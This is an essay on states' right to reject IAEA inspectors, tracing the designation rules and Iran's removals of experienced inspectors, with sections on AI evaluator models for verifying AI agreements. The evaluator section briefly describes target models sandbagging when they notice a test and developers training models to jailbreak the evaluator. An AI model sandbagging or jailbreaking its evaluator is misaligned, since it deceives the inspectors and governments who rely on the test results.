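# Inspected states' right to reject evaluators, from IAEA inspectors to AI evaluator models

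## Inspectors, designation and the idea of an AI evaluator

In September 2023 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, that several of its inspectors could no longer work in the country. They were among the agency's leading experts on uranium enrichment, which can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material, and the agency lost about a third of its core group of experienced inspectors for Iran. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, Director General Grossi (2023) condemned the decision but acknowledged that Iran's agreement with the agency formally permits it.

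The right to reject an individual inspector is an ordinary part of nuclear verification, and it may soon matter for artificial intelligence too. Governments that agreed to limit AI would need a way to check on each other, and some researchers propose that AI models do part of the checking. An inspected state could then ask to refuse a model because a rival built it, much as states now refuse inspectors.

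### Safeguards, and who decides what

Safeguards are the measures the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material in civilian use stays in civilian use. According to the IAEA, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. This agreement covers all of the state's nuclear material in peaceful use. An older type of agreement, which the IAEA still applies in some states, covers only specified facilities or materials.

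These agreements follow a common template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called by its document number, INFCIRC/153. A state that signs one accepts safeguards on nuclear material anywhere on its territory or under its control. It keeps a national system of accounts for that material, gives the agency information about the material and the relevant features of its plants, and takes whatever steps inspectors need to do their work. The agency has both a right and a duty to apply safeguards, and it must take its own measurements rather than rely only on the state's accounts.

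The stated aim is to detect in good time any diversion of "significant quantities" of material to weapons or to unknown purposes, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. The agency relies mainly on accountancy. Each plant is divided into zones where the operator measures everything that enters and leaves, and the agency's technical conclusion for each zone is the amount of material unaccounted for, with limits of accuracy. Cameras and seals supplement the accounts.

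The IAEA's Director General runs the agency's staff and reports problems to the Board of Governors, which is made up of member governments and decides what to do about them. The Board also approves safeguards agreements. According to the opening of the 1972 template for these agreements, the Board asked the Director General to use it in negotiating them. On a report from the Director General, the Board can call on a state to take an "essential and urgent" step without delay, even while the state and the agency are still arguing about what the agreement means.

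The Board also has a stronger power. If it finds that the agency is *not able to verify* that no diversion has taken place, it may report the matter to the member states and to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, but it does not have to prove that the state diverted anything, and the state cannot take the finding to arbitration. A Director General who loses his best inspectors can protest, as Grossi did, and refer repeated refusals to the Board, but he cannot overrule the state.

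### Designation

Before an IAEA inspector can work in a state, the agency must formally authorise that inspector for that state. This step, called designation, requires the state's consent. The state can object when the agency proposes the inspector or at any later time.

The template gives no reason for requiring consent, but the clauses around it suggest that the purpose is to keep sensitive information from leaking. The agency must take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and it may ask only for the minimum of information that its task requires. If a state considers a plant's design information especially sensitive, it can keep the documents on its own premises and have inspectors examine them there. These rules restrict what an inspector can learn or pass on. Requiring consent also gives the state some control over who the inspector is. An inspector is a citizen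 of some country, had a career before the IAEA and will probably have one after it, and will remember what he or she saw inside an enrichment plant whatever the confidentiality clause requires. A government that doubts a person's discretion has good reason to reject that person beforehand, because it has no remedy once a secret is out.

An inspector who knows centrifuges well enough to notice an odd piece of piping would also learn the most from visiting a compliant site. An honest state guarding its technology and a dishonest state hiding a violation therefore have reason to refuse the same person, and outsiders cannot tell from an unexplained refusal which kind of state they are dealing with.

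### One test by an evaluator model, from start to finish

An inspectorate is the international body that verifies compliance with an agreement. An evaluator model is an AI model that the inspectorate uses to test another AI model, the target model, and judge the results. The following example and its numbers are invented. Suppose an agreement forbids its parties to deploy a model that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. A developer declares that its new model complies, and the inspectorate wants to check.

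The evaluator model writes 200 test tasks based on the wording of the rule and a description of the tools that the target model will have. Each task is a small simulated network containing a file that only an intruder could reach, along with a short program that detects whether the target model reached it. Fresh tasks matter because a developer that knew the tests in advance could train its model to fail exactly those.

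Next the evaluator model runs the tasks. The target model works inside a sealed computing environment, issuing commands and receiving the responses. When the target model fails, the evaluator model tries again with clearer instructions, a better tool or a smaller first step, because failure under unclear instructions is poor evidence of what a determined user could get the model to do. Testers call this elicitation. At ten attempts per task, the run produces 2,000 transcripts, each a full log of what the target model wrote and did and the responses it received.

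The evaluator model then reads the transcripts, because the detection programs show only whether the target model reached the file, and that result can overstate or understate the model's ability. The target model may have reached the file by exploiting a fault in the simulation, which would count unfairly against the developer. Or it may have stopped one step short after writing in its notes that the network looked like a test. Such deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging, whether the developer or the model itself is responsible.

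Finally, the evaluator model grades every transcript against a written scale and sends the result to the inspectorate. The result might be, for example, that the target model broke into 31 of the 200 networks, when the agreement allows at most 10. Human staff check a sample of the grades and make the decision.

A weak evaluator model can lose a violation at any of these steps. Suppose the target model does have the forbidden ability. The evaluator model writes tasks that could expose it with probability 0.90, elicits it with probability 0.80, notices it in the transcripts with probability 0.90 and grades it correctly with probability 0.95, each figure assuming that the earlier steps went well. The chance of catching the violation is

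0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.62.

If the inspectorate replaces this evaluator model with one that is equally good at everything except elicitation, where it succeeds half the time, the chance of detecting a violation drops to about 0.38. When either model misses a violation, the inspectorate receives the same report that the test found none. A nuclear inspector's accounts come with limits of accuracy in kilograms, but this report has no comparable measure of error. A clean result is informative only to the extent that the evaluator model can detect violations, so an inspectorate that has to swap evaluators after a refusal needs to know how much of that ability it has lost.

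### Why an inspectorate might want one

Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a system of this sort, which they call an "Evaluations Bot", in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, and which wants states to be able to agree to stop. They ask how the US and Chinese governments could verify a bilateral agreement when either might use state resources to cheat.

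Scher and Thiergart's case for the bot is mainly about secrecy. A serious evaluation may take repeated experiments on the target model, including fine-tuning (further training, used here to find abilities that a little training can bring out). The tester may also need direct access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and few governments would give that access to an official from a rival state. Scher and Thiergart list human inspectors, who would watch the tests alongside the developer's own researchers, as a low-tech option, but think it would be hard to give them enough access without risking security.

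The proposal is for the two countries to design the bot together and run it in a data centre that both trust. The bot would work on the sensitive material inside and release only a non-sensitive result. Because both countries helped design it, each could be confident that it is competent for the job and has no hidden mechanism for leaking secrets. The operators can also erase everything the bot recorded once the test is over, at least on hardware that both sides trust, which is an advantage over a human inspector.

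The same work describes a second, less cooperative arrangement, with no joint design. One country builds a classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, and the other country has to run it on all inputs and outputs of its own AI systems. The classifier returns little more than "permitted" or "not permitted", and an isolated multinational committee might review whatever it flags. Its workings are hidden from the country that runs it so that nobody there can learn to evade it. That country would have a rival's model that it cannot examine running inside its own facilities, and it might understandably want a right to refuse.

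The other reason Scher and Thiergart give is labour. They mention sorting large amounts of data, such as surveillance video from data centres, for signs of a violation. In the invented test above, a specialist who needed half an hour per transcript would take 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks, to read 2,000 transcripts. Many copies of an evaluator model could read them in parallel, and the inspectorate could keep its few human experts for the doubtful cases.

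They do not list speed as a reason, though it follows from the same arithmetic. By the time a six-month inspection is finished, the developer may well have replaced the model. MIRI's *Summary* of the work notes that, as of 2026, AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

None of this is ready to use. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of AI systems doing such confidential work as "medium" and put it one to four years away. Their main worry was that a model capable enough for the task may not be trustworthy. They also wanted better resistance to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to abandon its instructions. Jailbreaks are a particular problem for an evaluator model because its job is to read the target model's output, and a dishonest developer could train the target model to write them.

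The hardware also had gaps. Some chips offer a protected mode that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's data hidden from the other. On the Nvidia H100, then a leading AI chip, this mode worked for only one processor at a time, and Scher and Thiergart doubted that it would hold against a state with physical access. Models have become far more capable since they wrote, which helps with competence but does very little on its own to make states trust an AI evaluator.

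### Where AI diplomacy stands

No international AI agreement provides for inspections, and no inspectorate exists to carry them out. The United States and China have only a dialogue on AI.

The White House announced the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on 25 September 2026, during a visit by Xi Jinping to Washington ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general). China's State Council confirmed it the next day as the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both statements, which nearly match apart from the name. The two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither quoted passage mentions verification. The White House promised the next exchange by November, and the State Council promised it in November.

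According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he wanted the two sides in the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He added that a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen later that month would advance the dialogue.

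The two presidents met there on 19 November. The most definite result concerns weapons. Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The evidence for this agreement is his word in a television interview. The Chinese account of the talks pledged greater cooperation on AI in general terms, and Washington had not yet published an account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That is much vaguer than the agreement Bessent described. None of these reports mentions a separate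 session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place or whether the summit replaced it.

The United States seems unenthusiastic about anything broader. At the regional summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A day later he told reporters that the United States and China could work together on safeguards, as the Chinese state-run Global Times reported in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The two statements are compatible if he favours a bilateral deal over a multilateral treaty. His Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the summit. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in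 Miami.

The exchange of testing practices is the only item on Bessent's list that comes close to the subject of evaluators, and it falls far short of letting the other side's model do the testing.

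## How a state accepts or rejects an IAEA inspector

The IAEA's Statute, which opened for signature in 1956, gives states no veto over inspectors. Under Article XII, the agency designates them "after consultation with the State or States concerned". The article sets no deadline for this consultation, no procedure for objecting to the agency's choice, and no list of what the state must be told about the inspector. Once in the country, the inspector has a right to go to any place, see any data and speak to anyone whose work involves safeguarded material. The state can insist that its officials accompany the inspector, as long as they cause no delay.

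On its own, Article XII of the IAEA's Statute would let the agency hear a government's objections and send the inspector anyway. But the agency has its Article XII powers only as far as they are relevant to a particular arrangement with a state. Article III also obliges it to respect states' sovereign rights, subject to the Statute and to the agreements it concludes. The working rules are therefore in those agreements, and governments gained a veto over inspectors through the model agreements on which they are based.

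### The rules of 1961

In June 1960 the Board of Governors decided to circulate rules, annexed to the IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectors* (1960), that already contained most of today's procedure. The Director General writes to the state with the proposed inspector's name, nationality and grade, and certifies the inspector's qualifications. The state has 30 days to reply and may ask for further consultations. The Director General may designate the inspector only if the state accepts, so a state can block a designation by not replying. The state can also object at any time after designation. It never has to give a reason, and after each objection the Director General must propose someone else.

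A footnote defines "designation" here as assignment to a particular task, not recruitment. A refused inspector keeps the job and can inspect other countries. The rules also do not prohibit that inspector from studying the refusing state's reports at headquarters in Vienna.

Board members disagreed about who should be an inspector. One proposal would have limited the work to regular agency officials. A rival proposal would have drawn inspectors from a broad range of member states, including "representatives" of the countries that received nuclear supplies and of those that provided them. It would also have let an inspected country demand a place on the team for an inspector of its own choosing, and given the same right to a country that had supplied the material or special equipment through the agency.

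The Board put the question off for a year. According to the IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961), it then decided that the professional inspectors would be agency staff, whom the Director General would appoint once the Board had approved their applications. The same decision brought the 1960 rules into effect. Inspected states kept the right to reject an inspector but did not get the right to put their own on the team.

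Neither memorandum records why governments wanted that right, but the wording of the defeated proposal hints at a reason. If some governments thought of inspectors as representatives of countries, they would want a say over which country's representative came. The rules also show a general concern with limiting intrusion, since inspectors had to cause as little inconvenience as possible and use the entry points and travel routes that the state chose. The one limit on the veto, a referral to the Board for repeated refusals, was in the draft from the start.

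The 1961 rules are binding only once a state and the agency write them into an agreement. The same is true of the IAEA's 1965 safeguards document (INFCIRC/66 in its final version), the basis of the older, narrower agreements. India and two other states still had such agreements at the end of 2018, according to *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (IAEA, 2019).

### Consent under INFCIRC/153

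The 1972 template for comprehensive agreements made the veto standard. Paragraph 9 of the IAEA's text requires the agency to "secure the consent of the State" to each designation, and paragraph 85 sets out how. The Director General proposes the inspector in writing, giving the person's name, qualifications, nationality, grade and other relevant particulars. The state again has 30 days to reply and needs no reason to refuse. If the state objects, the agency must propose one or more alternatives.

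Since the state always learns the inspector's nationality, it could refuse every inspector from a given country. Neither paragraph forbids this.

Paragraph 85 also covers the removal of an inspector whom the state has already accepted. When the state asks for a removal, the Director General "shall immediately inform the State of the withdrawal of the designation". He has no stated power to refuse the request and no notice period in which to train a replacement. The agency must name the inspectors when it announces a routine inspection, at least a week ahead for most facilities and at least 24 hours ahead for those handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent. A government could therefore ask for an inspector's withdrawal before the team arrives.

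The agency needs inspectors soon after an agreement enters into force, to check the design of the state's plants and its opening declaration of nuclear material. Under the template, the two sides should complete these designations within 30 days if possible. If they cannot, the agency designates inspectors temporarily. Paragraph 85 does not make clear whether a state could refuse a temporary inspector too. The purpose of temporary designation suggests that it should not be able to, but paragraph 9 requires the state's consent to designation and makes no exception.

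When a state signs an agreement based on the template, these clauses become law. East Germany's agreement, for instance, printed in the country's official law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), repeats the template's provisions on withdrawal and visas almost word for word.

In practice, the agency usually treats silence as acceptance. Its guide for national authorities explains that most states accept proposed inspectors tacitly and write back only to refuse (IAEA, 2014). Paragraphs 9 and 85 require the opposite, and the guide disclaims any legal force. A state with only a comprehensive agreement could let the 30 days pass and then correctly say that it never consented. The custom works because most governments do not object to the proposed inspectors.

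### The Additional Protocol reverses the default

In the early 1990s, the discovery of undeclared nuclear work in Iraq and difficulties in checking North Korea's declarations led the IAEA to seek stronger powers. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1995) describes plans to give inspectors more information and access to more places. The agency could introduce some of these measures under existing agreements, but others needed new legal authority. The Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), which the Board approved in 1997, provided that authority. A state adopts it in addition to its safeguards agreement.

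Article 11 of the protocol changes the effect of a state's silence, so that it counts as acceptance. After the Board approves an official as a safeguards inspector, the Director General notifies the state, and the inspector counts as designated unless the state rejects the inspector within three months. A state cannot delay the deadline by claiming that the letter never came, because the protocol treats a notification as received seven days after the agency sends it by registered mail.

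Article 11 of the Additional Protocol does not list what the notification must include about the inspector. The details required by paragraph 85 of the safeguards agreement presumably still apply, because the agreement remains in force wherever it does not conflict with the protocol. For the same reason, the state can still object to an inspector after the three months, and it does not have to explain any objection. Article 11 also repeats the agreement's clause on withdrawing an inspector's designation at the state's request.

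Under the protocol, a state can still keep an inspector out by objecting in time, but it can no longer do so by doing nothing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021) therefore overstates the change when it describes states as agreeing "to accept IAEA inspector designations". The change matters most when a ministry is slow or disorganised, and much less when a government has already decided whether to object.

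States seem to have accepted the change with little resistance. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) reconstructs the main disputes in the committee that negotiated the text in 1996 and 1997. It has chapters on environmental sampling, advance notice of visits and the protection of confidential information, but none on the designation of inspectors. This is only indirect evidence, but the review would probably have given a chapter to any serious attack on the veto.

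The protocol is voluntary, so both defaults remain in use. At the end of 2018, by the IAEA's count, 129 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol, and another 45 had safeguards in operation under a comprehensive agreement alone. A state can also return to the older rule. Iran did so in February 2021 when it stopped applying a protocol it had signed but never ratified, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

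### One inspector under each text

Suppose the agency wants to send Lena Brandt, a fictional specialist in uranium enrichment. It posts its letter about her on 1 March, and the state receives it on 8 March.

| | Statute alone | 1961 rules, if in the agreement | INFCIRC/153 | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply due | No date | 7 April | 7 April | 8 June |
| The state does not reply | The agency may designate her after consulting the state | She cannot go | She cannot go under the written rule, though the agency customarily assumes acceptance | She counts as designated from 8 June |
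| The state refuses | The agency may designate her anyway | The agency proposes someone else | The agency proposes someone else | She cannot go, and the agency needs someone else |
| The state changes its mind in September | No provision | It may object, and the agency proposes someone else | Her designation ends at the state's request | Her designation ends at the state's request |
| Visa | No provision | "As speedily as possible" | "As quickly as possible" | Within one month of a request |

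The protocol helps the agency if the government forgets to answer, because Brandt can start work in June. But if the government wants to obstruct, the longer deadline works against the agency. Suppose the government refuses Brandt on the last permitted day, then does the same with two replacements. The agency's letter proposing each replacement arrives two weeks after the previous refusal. The third refusal comes on 4 July under INFCIRC/153, but under the protocol it comes on 6 January of the following year, ten months after the first letter.

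The agency can avoid most of this delay by proposing many people at once. Paragraph 9 allows it to answer an objection with several alternatives, and the protocol's procedure starts when the Board approves an inspector, which may be well before any particular inspection. The 2014 guide encourages states to accept the agency's proposed inspectors, because having enough of them helps the agency plan. A large reserve of accepted inspectors is much less help, however, if the state refuses the only people with a rare skill.

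### Visas

Even after the state accepts Brandt, she may need a visa, and the government can keep her out by not issuing one. The 1961 rules and paragraph 86 of INFCIRC/153 both require the state to issue visas quickly, but neither sets a deadline. So the government could accept her on 7 April and still be processing her visa application in September.

A government that wants to avoid a confrontation may do better to delay an inspector's visa than to object to the inspector. The delay looks like ordinary bureaucracy, and the clause on repeated refusals doesn't apply, because it covers only a refusal "to accept the designation" of inspectors and the government has accepted it. The agency could still invoke the opening of paragraph 9, which obliges the state to ensure that inspectors can do their work effectively. But the text sets no deadline, so the agency would have to argue about when a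 delay becomes a breach.

INFCIRC/153 lets the agency make some routine inspections without notice, but an inspector who has to apply for a visa before each trip alerts the state by applying. A text on strengthening safeguards published by the Acronym Institute therefore calls multiple-entry visas, long-term visas or visa-free entry "essential for no-notice inspections".

Article 12 of the Additional Protocol requires the state to give a designated inspector any necessary visa within one month of a request. The visa must allow repeated entry and remain valid for at least a year. A state that misses the deadline is clearly in breach, and the agency can say so without guessing at its motives. A government can still avoid this duty by having the inspector's designation withdrawn, since the duty applies only to designated inspectors.

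### The clause on repeated refusal

Only one sentence in INFCIRC/153 deals directly with abuse of the veto. Under paragraph 9, the Board would consider a state's "repeated refusal" to accept inspectors "with a view to appropriate action" if the refusal would impede inspections and the Director General refers it to the Board. An uncooperative state can argue about each of these conditions.

A single refusal does not count as repeated refusal, even if it removes the agency's best expert. The template does not define how many refusals count as repeated or over what period, so it is unclear whether one letter removing eight inspectors is one refusal or eight. A state might also argue that removing inspectors it had previously accepted is not a refusal "to accept" them. That argument seems weak, because the preceding sentence of paragraph 9 treats objections before and after designation alike.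 But a state can take an unsettled dispute over the meaning of its agreement to arbitration. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If either step is not completed within 30 days, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment.

The requirement that refusals impede inspections is hard to meet. For example, a hypothetical state might accept 60 inspectors, six of whom understand enrichment plants in depth, and then remove four of those six. The total would fall by 7 per cent, but the number of specialists would fall by 67 per cent. The state could truthfully reply that 56 inspectors remain and that every scheduled visit went ahead. The Director General would have to argue that inspections were worse even though they took place on time, which is difficult to prove when the evidence is what the removed specialists might have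 noticed.

Outsiders can hardly check such claims. The summary of the IAEA's report for 2018 gives totals of 2,195 inspections and about 13,600 days in the field, but not the number of inspectors each state had accepted or refused. The agency does not appear to publish those numbers, so no one can tell from public figures how common refusals are, or whether they fall mainly on people with particular skills.

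The Board also cannot take up the matter under this clause until the Director General refers it. Under the 1961 rules, he "may refer" repeated refusals if "in his opinion" they would impede inspections. INFCIRC/153 omits "in his opinion" and does not name anyone else to judge whether refusals impede inspections, so a state has more room to dispute that they do. The Director General also has to keep working with the state, and may reasonably fear that a referral will reduce the agency's access more than the refusals did.

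Paragraph 9 names no penalty if a case reaches the Board, and most of the Board's other powers are poorly suited to such a case. Under Article XII of the Statute, when the Board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it calls on the state to correct the breach and reports it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. If the state does not comply, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for supplied material back. For persistent violations, the agency's General Conference can suspend a member by a two-thirds vote on the Board's recommendation. A state that has only refused inspectors will answer that its agreement expressly allows this, so it has violated nothing. It would probably say the same if the Board used its power to demand "essential and urgent" action to order the state to readmit an inspector.

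The Board can avoid this difficulty by finding that the agency cannot verify the state's material, even if every refusal was lawful. But it must take into account whatever assurance the remaining measures provide. If a state refuses a few experts but leaves the cameras, the seals and dozens of other inspectors in place, the Board has good reason not to make that finding.

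## How Iran used the right to remove experienced inspectors

Iran has refused or removed IAEA inspectors at least five times since 2007. Article 9 of its safeguards agreement, which follows paragraph 9 of the 1972 template, allows it to do so without explanation. Iranian officials have usually given a reason anyway, so outsiders can compare the reasons with when Iran objected and what little is known about the inspectors.

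### 2007 and 2010

In January 2007, a month after the UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme, Iran asked the IAEA to withdraw the designations of 38 inspectors. Iranian politicians presented the request as a response to the sanctions. Press reports at the time said the 38 came from Western countries, but the agency did not publish their names or nationalities. The agency said it was discussing the request with Iran and still had enough designated inspectors to do its work.

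This removal involved far more inspectors than any later one that is publicly known. The agency said it still had enough inspectors to carry out its inspections, but it did not say whether any of the 38 had skills that the remaining inspectors lacked.

In June 2010, Iran barred two IAEA inspectors. The agency had just reported that a piece of equipment for experiments on uranium metal was gone from a laboratory in Tehran, and Iran called the report false and held the two inspectors responsible. The Security Council had also adopted new sanctions that month, so the report may not have been the only trigger. The agency said it had full confidence in both inspectors, whose nationalities it did not publish. In September 2010, it complained that Iran's repeated objections to inspectors who knew the country's facilities were hampering inspections. It gave no figure for the damage, but its complaint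 was now about the loss of experience rather than the number of inspectors.

An inspector who can lose access to a country for reporting something unwelcome has a reason to report less. There is no public evidence that any IAEA inspector has reported less for this reason, and it would be hard to detect.

### September 2023

On 13 September 2023, at a Board of Governors meeting, 62 states accused Iran of failing to comply with its safeguards obligations. France, Germany and the United Kingdom added their own statement. Three days later, Iran told Grossi that it was withdrawing the designations of several inspectors. It had recently removed another experienced inspector.

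The enrichment experts Iran removed made up about a third of the agency's core group for Iran. Grossi said that they had done "essential verification work" at the country's enrichment plants, but he did not give their number or nationalities. The nationalities were reported by Tasnim, a semi-official Iranian news agency, in *IAEA Inspectors Whose Designation Was Withdrawn by Iran Are French, German*. The article said that Iran seemed to be responding to the move against it in Vienna. It attributed the statement by the 62 states to the Board, which has only 35 members. Iran was apparently retaliating against a statement by governments, not a Board resolution.

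Iranian officials gave different reasons for removing the inspectors. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Nasser Kanaani, cited Article 9 and accused the United States and the three European countries of abusing the Board for political ends. *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* (Davenport, 2023) reports that in October Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the inspectors themselves had "politically oriented agendas". If Eslami had evidence of misconduct by particular inspectors, Iran could have presented it to the agency in September, and it would have been a much stronger argument than Kanaani's.

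Grossi called the removal "disproportionate and unprecedented" and, in November, a "very serious blow". "Unprecedented" is doubtful, since Iran had removed 38 inspectors in 2007, unless he meant the focus on top experts.

The agency has published only one measure of the effect, the one-third figure, and has not identified any inspection it had to cancel or any question it could no longer answer. The remaining inspectors also kept accounting for the uranium at the enrichment plants. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade, grew from 128 kilograms in November 2023 to an estimated 440.9 kilograms in June 2025. The agency had verified all but 8 kilograms of the June 2025 stock.

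Experts in enrichment matter more when something about a plant does not fit its declared design. In January 2023, inspectors on an unannounced visit to the Fordow enrichment plant noticed that Iran had connected two groups of centrifuges in a way it had not declared. A less experienced team might have measured the uranium correctly but missed the connection. No one knows whether inspectors missed anything similar after September 2023, and the agency would have no record of it if they had.

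### Iran's defence

Iran set out its case most fully in June 2025, just after the Director General reported to the Board that Iran's removal of experienced inspectors undermined effective safeguards. Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna (2025) replied in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* that removing inspectors was a "sovereign prerogative" under Article 9, that the agency had plenty of inspectors left, and that Iran had acted in response to a political move by the three European states.

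The agency accepts most of the legal argument. Its quarterly report of February 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), describes the removal as "formally permitted" by the agreement. The agency does not call the removal a breach, although in the same report it accuses Iran of contravening its legal obligations in another dispute, over when it must submit the designs of new plants. It objects to how Iran used the right, which it says "directly and seriously" affected verification, particularly at the enrichment plants.

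Iran overstates its case if it means that nothing limits its right to reject inspectors, because the safeguards agreement also obliges it to cooperate with the IAEA. Grossi appears to refer to that duty when he says the removal "openly contradicts" the cooperation due to the agency. But the agency has never tested in arbitration whether a state can breach the duty to cooperate by using a right the agreement expressly grants.

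The mission supported its second argument with figures from the agency's safeguards report for 2024. It said that at the end of that year, 274 inspectors worked in the agency's divisions and office dealing with Iran, 125 of them in the office devoted to the country. Iran had accepted a similar number of inspectors, 122 as of September 2025, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

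Iran was also the most heavily inspected of the 32 states that had safeguards agreements but no Additional Protocol in force. It accounted for 493 of the group's 682 inspections and 1,260 of the 1,895 days that inspectors spent on the work. Spread over 125 people, that is about ten days each in a year, so the agency was evidently not short of inspectors in general.

Iran's strongest point is the agency's conclusion for 2024. According to the mission, the agency found that declared nuclear material in 31 states, including Iran, had remained in peaceful use. The agency reached this conclusion for a full year without the removed experts, which is difficult to reconcile with a claim that their absence made verification impossible. However, Grossi made a narrower claim about how effectively the agency could inspect, and the conclusion covered only material that Iran had declared. Neither that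 conclusion nor the number of inspections shows how likely the agency would have been to notice undeclared work inside an enrichment plant.

Iran's mission was unusually frank about the political argument, saying that Iran "cannot reasonably be expected to place full confidence in inspectors from such states", meaning the three European ones. Its official explanation was now the inspectors' nationality, and it had dropped Eslami's claim about their personal agendas. Iran was treating IAEA inspectors as national representatives, an idea the Board rejected in 1961. Iraq had used similar reasoning against American inspectors in 1997.

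In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to accept 130 to 150 inspectors and generally to admit nationals of any country with which it had diplomatic relations. That wording let Iran keep out Americans but not French or German inspectors. Iran stopped carrying out the deal in February 2021, after the United States had left it, so the IAEA could rely little on the promise in 2023.

Iran has also raised the risk of leaks. In November 2026 it complained to the agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). Such an offer could tempt an inspector from any country who had seen inside a plant, or an Iranian technician, so it does little to justify singling out Europeans.

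### The Board's demand and the offer of four inspectors

On 19 September 2023, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States demanded that Iran reverse the removals immediately. In the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement on Iran's De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors* (2023), they said they would base their response on further reports from Grossi. The Board took no action at its November meeting, where Grossi reported the damage and said that the agency and Iran were discussing reinstatement.

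On 5 June 2024, nearly nine months after the removals, the Board passed a resolution in which, according to the IAEA, it called on Iran to "reverse its withdrawal of the designations of several experienced Agency inspectors". The Board also pressed Iran about uranium traces at undeclared sites, a dispute that had already lasted five years. That same month, Eslami told Grossi that Iran's position on the inspectors was unchanged and "will remain as it is".

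Grossi made more progress by negotiating. On 14 November 2024 he met President Masoud Pezeshkian and other officials in Tehran, and Iran agreed to *consider* accepting four additional experienced inspectors. They also discussed halting the growth of Iran's stock of 60 per cent enriched uranium, and two days later the agency confirmed that Iran had begun preparing to do so at two enrichment plants. In his statement to the Board on 20 November, Grossi welcomed the decision on the inspectors (IAEA, 2024).

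The next day the Board adopted another resolution, repeating that Iran urgently had to resolve the questions about undeclared material and asking Grossi for a comprehensive assessment of them. Iran then resumed producing uranium enriched to 60 per cent at its earlier rate, and in early December it sharply increased production at Fordow. On 12 December the agency formally proposed the four inspectors. Iran refused them in a letter dated 16 December, citing developments before the Board's session that had ended up "compromising the joint efforts by Iran and the Agency". Grossi reported that he deeply regretted the refusal. The agency has not published the inspectors' nationalities or specialities.

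The refusal left the agency no worse off than in October, because none of the four inspectors had started work. Iran had not promised to accept them, and it might have refused them even without the resolution. Accepting them would not have reversed the removals of 2023 either, since the agency described the four as "additional" inspectors. But Iran had linked their acceptance to the Board's conduct, and it refused them after the Board passed a resolution it disliked.

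Also in December, Iran agreed to let the agency inspect Fordow more often and more intensively, because production there had risen so much. The agency still could not send the four people it most wanted to add.

The Board's demand failed partly because only Iran could restore a designation, and the Board could not force it to. The agency's February 2025 report covers the whole dispute but mentions no formal referral under the clause on repeated refusals, and that clause carries no penalty anyway.

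Iran said it had removed the inspectors because of political action in the Board, so demanding their return in another hostile resolution was likely to strengthen its stated reason for keeping them out. The Iranian government might have found a quiet arrangement politically easier to accept than a public order.

Postponing the November resolution so that Grossi could finish his negotiation would have set a poor precedent. The Board would have softened its response to possible undeclared nuclear material in return for inspectors whom Iran had only agreed to consider. Iran would also have learned that it could remove experts and later trade their replacements for something else. The Board's decision to go ahead was defensible, but it did not return any of the removed inspectors to the enrichment plants.

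The Board went much further on 12 June 2025, when it found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and found that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. The Director General's report to the Board had identified undeclared material and activities and Iran's limited cooperation as the main unresolved issues. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, before it was clear how Iran would respond to the finding in the longer term.

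### The pages from Fordow

Iran's August 2025 objection is the only one since 2010 for which it named a specific act by the inspectors. On 14 May 2025 two inspectors finished a visit to Fordow and took some pages of the plant's design questionnaire to Vienna. They should have left the pages in the agency's working space at Fordow. The agency returned them on 26 May and wrote to Iran the next day that it regretted the oversight. These facts come from the IAEA's September 2025 report on Iran's safeguards agreement.

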